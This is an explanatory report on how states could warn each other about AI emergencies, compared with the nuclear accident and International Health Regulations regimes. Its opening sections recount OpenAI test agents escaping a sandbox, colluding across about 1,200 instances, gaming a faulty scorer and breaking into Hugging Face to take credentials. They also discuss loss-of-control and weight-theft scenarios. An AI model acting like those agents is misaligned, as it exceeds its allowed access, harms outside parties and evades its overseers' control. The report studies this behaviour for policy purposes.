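# International notification and crisis communication for AI emergencies

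## What an international AI emergency is and what a warning system has to do

International notification means one state telling other states, or an international body, that a dangerous event has happened or may be under way. Crisis communication means governments talking to each other once such an event threatens to set them against each other. States have long had rules and equipment for both in nuclear safety and military affairs, and for notification in public health, but they are only beginning to develop them for AI. The best-documented event of the kind that would call for them is a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download.

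### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruders were AI agents (models set up to carry out a task on a computer by themselves) run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have had no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents trying to get a better score on the test reached the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and copied private code.

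METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with staff of Redwood Research, another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

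Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in, that the company did not know which model the system used, and that it had notified law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI flagged agents' activity inside its own network. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and called Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July. OpenAI and METR each published a technical report on 26 August.

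Press accounts were harsher about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the breach until after the FBI had heard of it. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in Reuters' reporting but did not specify them, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI's own dates fit Reuters' account on this point, since its alarm came three days after Hugging Face announced that it had gone to the authorities.

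### Incident, emergency, crisis

People use these words loosely, and a warning system has to keep them apart because each calls for a different response.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. This definition is wider than that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual from potential harm. It grades events that cause actual harm as incidents, serious incidents or disasters, and calls an event that could have led to harm a "hazard". The harms listed in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* range from injury and disrupted infrastructure to violations of human rights. Separating actual from potential harm is sensible for statistics but less so for warning,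 because a warning is most useful before the harm has happened.

An AI emergency is an incident that needs urgent action beyond what the developer or one agency can do alone. It becomes international when the cause, the harm or the means of stopping it lie in more than one state. This definition doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. If a welfare agency's software wrongly strips thousands of people of benefits over several years, the harm is grave, but other states don't need to act urgently. The theft of a powerful model can be an emergency before anyone is hurt. Governments have begun to use the category. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The paper deals with catastrophes, events that could be expected to kill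 at least dozens of people. A warning system has to act before incidents reach that level, because by then most would already be widely known.

A crisis exists when leaders in at least two states believe that an event may bring them into serious confrontation and that they have little time to decide. Because a crisis depends on these beliefs, a small incident can cause one, and a large emergency may not if everyone handles it openly.

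By these definitions, the Hugging Face intrusion was an incident and arguably an emergency, because OpenAI could not have cleaned up without the owners of several outside accounts, a software supplier and Hugging Face itself. It was not a crisis, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier attributes to luck. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine the same events with a Chinese company's model and concludes, "This would be an international crisis." He does not argue the point at length, but his thought experiment changes only the developer's nationality and keeps the agents' actions and the damage the same.

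### The kinds of event at issue

Most of the specialist literature on AI emergencies focuses on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and those responsible cannot readily stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness, lists it first among three scenarios. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds the term in California's AI safety statute and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases in which it is "impossible". Other states that receive a warning can help contain the system if control can still be regained, but otherwise they can only protect themselves from it.

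July's intrusion meets about half of the definition. The agents were plainly outside human direction, and OpenAI had closed one escape route on 5 and 6 July only for agents to find another by the 8th. But once staff understood what was going on, they could stop the test. (Not all at once: OpenAI reported the workloads of the model family shut down by 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on the 29th.)

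Theft of model weights, by contrast, has no visible effect on the day it happens, so other states will learn of it only if someone tells them. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently, because the developer cannot recall it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, urges governments to help protect weights partly for this reason.

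Criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors can misuse a model without stealing it if a suitable one is available for hire or download. Hugging Face at first thought that something like this had happened to it, involving either a commercial model with its restrictions broken or a freely downloadable one that had none. OpenAI expects attackers to copy what its agents did by accident, and tells other companies to treat such attacks as a credible near-term threat.

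Another kind of emergency is a malfunction that a foreign state mistakes for an attack. To the victim, the July intrusion looked like a hostile operation, and OpenAI itself writes that the agents behaved like coordinated human attackers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the American state broadcaster VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that if an event affected nuclear command systems, the leaders of both countries should be told quickly.

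### The chain from detection to investigation

Seven things have to go right between the first sign of trouble and an agreed account of what happened. The July intrusion mostly involved companies, but it shows what each of the seven involves.

1. Detection. Someone has to notice the event and grasp what it is. OpenAI had chances. An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' message board, and the responders on call advised that the test could go on. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server; they rebuilt it, and testing resumed on the 7th. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".
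2. Report to a government. Hugging Face went to law enforcement. Reuters' Courtney Rozen reported on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the US president's technology adviser, had received a briefing, two days after OpenAI's public statement.
3. Decision to notify. An official has to judge that the event concerns another state. The tests on offer disagree. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Had Hugging Face been a Chinese company, Triolo's test would have required a notification and Chan's probably would not.
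4. Message. It has to give the recipient something to act on. On 16 July the most that anyone could have written was that an autonomous agent had broken into a company and that nobody knew whose it was.
5. Channel. The message needs a known contact point at the other end, with someone awake who believes the sender. OpenAI and Hugging Face already did business together. Two rival governments may have no working contact at the right level.
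6. Joint response. Each side holds part of the remedy. OpenAI could stop the agents, while Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials, and had already cancelled two of them when OpenAI called.
7. Investigation. Someone has to establish the cause, and above all whether there was intent. Even with full logs this took weeks, and the answers differ. Hugging Face's engineers, whose timeline Schneier reproduces, believed that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

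If an early step in the chain fails, every later step fails too. Even the best hotline cannot carry a warning if the developer has not noticed that its agents have escaped its control.

### Two failures to prevent

The chain has to prevent harm that spreads because nobody passed on a warning. A small example occurred in July. On 28 July, more than two weeks after the intrusion ended, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it would continue notifying the owners. Little harm seems to have resulted, but with a more destructive system, those two weeks would have been the time to act.

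A warning system also has to prevent retaliation for an accident. Suppose the agents had got into a foreign hospital's network and the hospital's government had asked Washington about it on 14 July. American officials would have truthfully denied any operation, but they could not have given the real explanation, because OpenAI did not find it until 20 July. Until then, the denial would not have reassured the hospital's government, because a guilty government would have said the same thing.

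These two aims require different kinds of message. A warning meant to limit spreading harm should go out early and to many recipients, and it can leave open who is to blame as long as it explains what to look for and what to switch off. A message meant to prevent retaliation goes to one government, and the sender has to admit where the system came from and give evidence for it. If that message is sent early, it may well be wrong. Any workable system will therefore have to let a state correct its first message without treating the correction as proof of bad faith.

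### Why AI fits the chain badly

Private companies hold the facts about an AI emergency. A government can inspect a reactor or run its own laboratory tests on a virus, but the record of what an unreleased model did on a developer's servers is in the developer's logs. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois may not have obliged OpenAI to report the July intrusion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's plan for overseeing the most powerful models, in the final copy shown to companies in early August, contained no process for public incident reporting. OpenAI invited METR's investigators in and set the period they could examine. They found the company forthcoming, but another developer, or OpenAI in another incident, might not be, and its government would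 then have little to tell anyone else.

Software also crosses borders without anything that a border guard, customs officer or radar operator would see. When a reactor accident sends fallout over neighbouring countries, they can measure it. Hugging Face saw an intruder arriving from a machine that belonged to an unconnected third party. Its records contained the name of an OpenAI server, but the connection became clear only when OpenAI called with the rest of the evidence. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares this with a second case, in which OpenAI agents working on web-research tasks from May onwards left about 17,000 edits on a dormant German-language programming wiki. The agents chose the site because an old feature let them write to it, regardless of its location or owner. Australia has since reported an OpenAI agent in a government health data portal.

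The states that would most need to warn each other are competing to develop the technology. Washington and Beijing agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but a useful warning about a model tends to reveal what the model can do and how its developer failed to contain it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Triolo told VOA that before either government can warn the other, it needs a domestic system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments then have to agree on which incidents warrant a call.

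## The duty to notify a nuclear accident

A treaty has required states to warn one another of nuclear accidents since 1986. Governments negotiated it in the months after Chernobyl, because the Soviet Union had let radioactive material drift over its neighbours for more than two days before admitting to an accident. The treaty is an obvious model for AI because it makes a government answerable for accidents at private companies as well as at its own sites. But it works as well as it does partly because anyone downwind can measure fallout, and an AI accident produces no equivalent signal for other countries to measure.

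### From the explosion to the announcement

An experiment on reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ended in an explosion at about 1.24 am on Saturday 26 April 1986, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering reference work. By 2.15 local officials had met and decided to stop cars from entering or leaving Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived. So some officials knew within an hour that something was badly wrong, but the Soviet government sent no warning abroad.

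Sweden found out for itself on Monday 28 April, when a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, reacted to an employee's shoes. The Kyiv Post gives the time as 7:30 a.m. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reports an alarm at 9 a.m. Chernobyl time, which was 7 a.m. in Sweden. By either account, about 56 hours had passed since the explosion. Forsmark's managers looked for a leak in their own plant, found none, and sent about 800 people away. Similar readings soon came in from other parts of Sweden and from Finland.

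Swedish scientists then worked backwards to the source. Jensen and Lindhe explain in *Monitoring the fallout* that early measurements by the country's defence research institute showed that the material came from a reactor accident, not a bomb. The weather service already calculated every day where the air over Sweden had come from, and that morning's calculation pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Within hours, the Swedes had correctly identified a Soviet reactor accident, but they first suspected the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, because it was the nearest large Soviet one.

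Moscow denied everything for six hours, according to Time. At 9 pm Moscow time, a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement from the Council of Ministers, which said that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor, that measures were under way and that a commission was at work. The broadcast came nearly 68 hours after the explosion and about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. The statement gave no time for the accident, no estimate of the release and no advice to people downwind. UPI (1986) reported the same day that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident. The White House told reporters that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

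Sweden was lucky that the accident happened at the end of April. The main danger to the public was contaminated milk, and most dairy cows were still in their winter stalls, so the authorities could tell farmers in the affected regions to keep them there. Had the accident happened a month later, cows would have been grazing on contaminated grass during the two days of silence.

### Two treaties in five months

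The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It already had non-binding guidelines from 1983 and 1984 on reporting accidents across borders and on emergency help. On 21 May 1986 its board called for treaties on both subjects.

Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on drafts of two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. In a history of the IAEA, Fischer calls this a speed record for intergovernmental agreements. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect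 on 27 October. The assistance treaty followed in February 1987.

Public anger explains some of the speed, and greater Soviet openness also helped. In early May Moscow invited the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, who became the first outsider to inspect the site when he flew over it. In late August Soviet experts spoke frankly in Vienna about most of the reactor's design defects, though Fischer notes that they still tended to blame the operators.

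### What the notification treaty requires

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) is seven pages long, and most of its substance is in the first seven articles.

Under Article 1, the duty to notify applies when an accident meets three conditions. It must involve a facility or activity of a state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Confirmed harm is not necessary. The facilities and activities covered include any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, medical and industrial sources, and power supplies on spacecraft. The article sets no threshold for dose or quantity released, so the state where the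 accident happens is the first to judge whether the accident meets these conditions.

Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope. He wanted a duty to notify any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border, and argued that the duty should stand until it became clear that other states were safe. Sweden's expert accepted the general wording but suggested that neighbouring states write "well-defined trigger levels" into their own agreements, which article 9 allows. *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, a law review note, later proposed amending the convention to cover lesser incidents as well as accidents.

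Under article 2 the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected. The notice must include the nature of the accident, when it happened and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state can notify other states directly or through the agency. The treaty sets no deadline in hours. More detailed information must follow "promptly", which the treaty also doesn't define.

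Article 3, which lets states give notice of other nuclear accidents if they choose, was a compromise over nuclear weapons. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons in the treaty. On the last morning, several experts, including Iran's, asked the Dutch chairman to try again. He found a sentence that everyone could accept because it says only that states "may notify". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China then indicated that they would give notice of weapons accidents with effects abroad. Sweden accepted the compromise "only with the greatest reluctance". France called the limit on the treaty's scope regrettable, but also claimed that every state had an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger its security.

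Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass a notification at once to all parties, all its member states, any other state that may be affected and the relevant international organisations. The IAEA passes on the follow-up details to those who ask.

The follow-up has to cover eight things under article 5:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the cause, known or assumed, and how the accident is likely to develop
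- the character of the release, including its composition, quantity and height
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release is likely to behave over time

The state has to provide only the information it has at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops. I think the most useful words in the treaty may be "assumed or established", because they allow a government to name a probable cause without confirming it.

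Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence. Article 6 obliges the sender to promptly answer further questions from affected states, "as far as is reasonably practicable". Under article 7, each party names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list.

The remaining articles are mostly routine legal provisions, and they offer little means of enforcing the duty to notify. If negotiation does not settle a dispute within a year, it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out of that procedure, as article 11 permits. The convention sets no penalty for failing to notify and gives the IAEA no power to inspect a site where it suspects an accident.

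### Asking for help

The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency (1986) covers how states request and give help after the warning. A state that needs help may ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began somewhere else. It must specify what it needs or work that out with the state providing help. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

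The state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory, while the foreign team's leader supervises the team's people and equipment. Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn during the work and use it only for the assistance. Helpers can provide assistance free or ask for reimbursement, and when deciding whether to provide it free, they must consider, among other things, the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities.

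Much of the text protects the helpers. The host must give them immunity from arrest and legal process for acts in the course of their duties, and exempt them and their equipment from taxes. If they cause damage, the host may not sue them and must handle claims from third parties, except in cases of wilful misconduct. States may opt out of these protections in whole or in part. Without the rules, a government would have to negotiate each point during the emergency.

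Brazil made the first request under the treaty in 1987, after scrap collectors in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. The treaty's broad wording proved useful within a year, because the accident did not involve a reactor.

### The machinery in Vienna

The IAEA runs the system through its Incident and Emergency Centre, which is on call around the clock. National contact points post and read alerts on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. The IAEA also keeps the Response and Assistance Network, a database in which countries record what help they are willing to provide, case by case, at short notice.

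The International Nuclear Event Scale, by contrast, is a tool for explaining an event to the public. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", with Chernobyl at level 7. According to Fischer, experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) built the scale from French and Japanese ideas and began a trial in 1990. By the end of that year, 25 states were using it and had undertaken to report any event at level 2 or above within 24 hours. This voluntary commitment is in one respect stricter than the treaty, since it sets a numerical threshold and a deadline. It also covers events far too small to affect a neighbouring state.

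Exercises keep the arrangements in working order. The largest, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years. The 2025 edition simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant over 36 hours on 24 and 25 June, and more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes* (2025). World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* (2025) reported that participants practised real-time decisions and emergency communication under the notification convention. The IAEA declared the exercise a success on the day it ended, which is stronger evidence of wide participation than of good performance.

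The NEA was responsible for tracking what governments outside the accident country decided to do. This matters because governments can respond differently to the same warning. After Chernobyl, they set such different limits for radioactivity in food that the same strawberries could be fit to eat in one country but not in the next.

A smaller exercise, also centred on Cernavodă, tested international assistance. Teams from eight countries and the IAEA answered simulated requests for help and surveyed radiation from the air and from cars. The IAEA judged that they cooperated effectively.

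### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

Japan's regulator was in touch with the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day the earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan did not try to hide the accident, but the quality of the information it then provided was a problem. It first rated the accident at level 4, raised it to 5 on 18 March and reached 7 only on 12 April. Meanwhile, foreign governments drew their own conclusions. The US government advised Americans to stay 50 miles (80 km) from the plant when Japan's evacuation zone had a radius of 20 km. The IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo to press for better information.

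Article 5 covers only the data that the notifying state has, and for days nobody had good data from inside the reactors. After the accident, IAEA members asked the agency to analyse such information itself and publish forecasts of what might happen, instead of only relaying what it received. South Korea also complained that it had received no warning when the plant's operator began releasing mildly radioactive water into the sea on 4 April. This exposed another weakness in the treaty, which required a warning only if the release could have mattered for safety in another state and left Japan to judge that first.

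The ruthenium case was more like Chernobyl. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an event that could explain it, and none acknowledged one. France's radiation safety institute calculated that the release had probably happened between the Volga and the Urals, and that it was large enough to require protective measures for people within a few kilometres of the source. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Russia's state nuclear company denied responsibility.

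The responsible state may not have broken the treaty. Concentrations in the rest of Europe were too low to harm health, so it could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad. Independent detection established that there had been a release, and roughly how big it was and where it came from, but this was not enough to make a government admit to it.

### How well the model fits AI

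Several of the convention's provisions would be useful for AI with little change: round-the-clock contact points, a short first message with details to follow, permission to report an assumed cause, and the rule that a state is responsible for companies under its jurisdiction. A treaty with that last rule would have required the United States to give notice of the Hugging Face intrusion if the victim had been abroad. It would have done little good before 20 July, however, because OpenAI itself did not make the connection until then.

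Detection from abroad is the largest gap between the nuclear and AI cases. Sweden could learn that a Soviet reactor had failed without Soviet cooperation because it had wind data and about 25 radiation stations, set up at the end of the 1950s to follow fallout from weapons tests. A government considering whether to conceal a reactor accident has to take into account that other countries may detect it within days, which weakens the motives for concealment examined in a later section. AI systems can also leave traces abroad, as the OpenAI agents that edited a German-language wiki did, but investigators cannot trace activity on a foreign server to a developer in the way they can use wind data to trace fallout to a reactor.

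An AI system may also have no single, fixed location. Under the nuclear treaty, states report an accident's exact location, and the weather then narrows down which neighbours need to know. A copied model can run on rented machines in several countries at once and move between them, and any state with an internet connection may be within reach. If the duty were to tell only the "physically affected" states, the sender would have to guess which those were. Article 4 of the convention is the better model here, because under it a central body passes the warning to everyone. Italy's losing argument also looks stronger for AI than it did for reactors. If nobody can tell where a system has gone, the safer rule is to warn others until the danger to them has been excluded.

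Military AI systems would raise the problem of article 3 again, and it would be harder to solve. Negotiators could leave out warheads and still cover power reactors because the two are different objects, but a company and an army can use the same AI model.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an AI counterpart of article 1. Its eight criteria, drawn from rules in nuclear safety, public health, finance and other fields, sort AI incidents into those that need international coordination, those that deserve an alert, and those that need no international response. As under the nuclear treaty, escalation can come before any harm occurs. The theft of model weights, help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a developer's loss of control leads to escalation at once. An incident meets the cross-border test if containing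 it requires international coordination, which suits software better than a test of whether anything physical has crossed a border.

Of ten cases assessed against the criteria, five were classed as needing coordination, two as alerts and three as needing nothing. One of the three concerned military targeting, which was excluded because the framework preserves existing exemptions, much as the 1986 duty excluded weapons. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harms that build up slowly across millions of users. A duty to report the time of an accident does not fit such harms because they have no moment of onset.

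*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows from domestic nuclear regulation and from American rules for aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then coordinate containment and demand access to find the cause. A government needs such a report before it can notify anyone else. But Ortega's scheme applies only to models already released to the public, so it would not have covered the research model in the Hugging Face intrusion.

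## How the International Health Regulations turn an outbreak into a global alert

Unlike the nuclear convention, the International Health Regulations give officials a set list of questions to answer and a deadline in hours. This treaty requires 196 states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Governments adopted the current version, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), two years after the SARS epidemic, and it took effect in June 2007. It covers illness of any origin, including diseases not yet identified.

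### An unknown illness in Ituri

On 24 April 2026, a health worker in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell ill with fever and bleeding, and later died. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area of the province (WHO, 2026). Four health workers there had died within four days.

Under the Regulations, clinics and local officials pass such reports upwards, and national officials have 48 hours to assess any that are urgent. They use Annex 2, a one-page flow chart with the formal title *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For everything else of potential international concern, officials answer four questions:

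1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise officials reassess when they know more. They always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, because these have spread across borders before.

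On 5 May nobody knew that the illness in Mongbwalu was Ebola, so it would have entered the chart as an event of unknown cause. The answer to question 1 was yes, since Annex 2 lists cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact. The answer to question 2 was also yes, because the cause was unknown and the death rate was high. Those two answers were enough to require notification. The answer to question 3 was probably yes too, as Ituri borders Uganda and South Sudan and attracts traders and miners, while question 4 was hard to answer without a diagnosis. An official in Kinshasa who had the report on 5 May would have had to assess it by the 7th and notify WHO by the 8th, a week before laboratories identified the virus on the 15th.

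A rapid response team investigated the outbreak on 13 May. The provincial laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative because that test detects a different species of the virus. The national laboratory then found Ebola in eight of 13 samples, and sequencing identified the rarer Bundibugyo species, for which there is no licensed vaccine. WHO describes a four-week gap between the first symptoms and confirmation, though by its own dates the gap was about three weeks. On the day of confirmation, a Ugandan laboratory also confirmed the virus in a man who had died in Kampala on 14 May. When WHO published its account of the outbreak, its staff were still asking the two countries' contact points for the official notification.

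Governments also have some freedom over when the 24 hours begin. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* tells the British contact point to get the health ministry's approval and to notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a disease that must always be reported. If officials strongly suspect such a disease but have not confirmed it, they "may" discuss it with WHO.

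### How WHO raises the alarm

WHO can act before a government reports an outbreak. Article 9 allows it to use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists or neighbouring states, and article 10 lets it ask the country concerned to verify them. The country has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. Other states must also tell WHO within 24 hours if imported or exported cases give them evidence of a risk elsewhere. WHO can offer to help assess an outbreak. If the country refuses and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other states what it knows.

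A government that reports early gets some privacy in return. WHO uses the notification to verify and assess the event, and does not generally share it with other states until conditions such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread apply. A country can also consult WHO, on the same terms, about an event that does not meet the test for notification.

The highest alert under the 2005 text was a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether an event qualifies after consulting the country where the outbreak is happening, but the country cannot veto the decision. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general must seek advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts on whether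 the event qualifies.

In May 2026 both governments agreed, so Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the emergency before the committee had met, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reported. His statement, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated 17 May, 12 days after the first alert. By then officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Tedros treated the gaps in the evidence as a reason to act, because the high share of positive results among the first samples and the many unexplained deaths across the province suggested that the true outbreak was probably much larger. The committee met on 19 May and rated the risk high regionally but low globally.

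After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them. WHO's immediate advice on 17 May was to isolate patients, screen travellers leaving the affected countries and keep contacts from travelling abroad for 21 days. WHO also advised other countries not to close their borders, because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings.

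The two countries then fared very differently. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). In Congo, WHO counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November. Both had the same alert on the same day, so it cannot explain the difference. The alert was fast by historical standards, but it did not give local responders the capacity to act on it. In Ituri, fighting kept response teams from reaching people, and several of the contacts that health workers had listed by mid-May fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them.

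### Do officials agree on what to report?

Annex 2 depends on words such as "serious" and "unusual", which officials can read differently. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein et al., 2011) tested this by sending ten invented outbreaks to the contact points of 193 countries and asking which ones they would notify. About three-quarters replied. Median agreement was 80% on the six outbreaks that most officials would have notified and 55%, close to an even split, on the other four. The officials also tended to notify events that an expert panel considered too harmless to report.

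A separate study, *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the Annex 2 instrument against emerging disease events. The instrument flagged 95.6% of the events of real international concern but ruled out only 38% of the rest, and just over a third of the events it flagged were of real concern. This probably overstates the false-alarm rate in practice, because the researchers applied the instrument to every event, including ones that a sensible official would have dismissed immediately. The study defends accepting many false alarms because a missed epidemic does far more harm than a needless report, but only while the number of reports stays low. It also cites earlier research that found little evidence that countries used Annex 2 routinely.

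Both studies suggest that a short, vague test lets officials catch the worst events, but that they will disagree about moderate ones. The experts on Emergency Committees have a similar difficulty. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed 101 statements by these committees and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria for an emergency.

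### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19

Reluctance to raise the alarm did more damage in the two worst failures of the system than any confusion about the test.

The West African Ebola epidemic began in a Guinean village in December 2013 and spread for about three months before anyone identified it. Guinea notified WHO on 23 March 2014. Liberia confirmed cases within days, and on 31 March the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the spread was unprecedented. Sierra Leone confirmed cases in late May. By any reading of the definition, this was an emergency by June at the latest, but WHO did not declare one until 8 August.

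In 2015, an independent WHO-appointed panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, criticised the delay. It proposed a new level of alert below the full emergency, so that the director-general would have an option between declaring an emergency and issuing no alert. *Post-Ebola reforms* (Moon et al., 2017) compared seven major reviews of the epidemic, which found that poor compliance with the Regulations had contributed to the slow response. Many countries had not built the surveillance systems they had promised. Some also feared the travel and trade restrictions that often follow a report.

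For COVID-19 the record runs almost day by day:

- 30 December 2019: Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leak.
- 31 December: WHO staff learn of the cluster from a statement on the authority's website and from ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service run by infectious-disease specialists.
- 1 January 2020: WHO asks China to verify the reports.
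- 3 January: China replies that it has 44 cases.
- 5 January: WHO publishes its first outbreak notice.
- 11 January: Chinese scientists publish the genome of a new coronavirus.
- 13 January: Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
- 20 January: Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people.
- 22 and 23 January: the Emergency Committee meets and splits, and Tedros does not declare an emergency.
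- 30 January: the committee meets again, and he declares one.

A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause meets two of the criteria in Annex 2, so China had a duty to notify WHO from the end of December. WHO is allowed to use unofficial sources, and this worked well here, because its staff knew of the cluster within a day of the leak. China took longer than the allowed 24 hours to reply.

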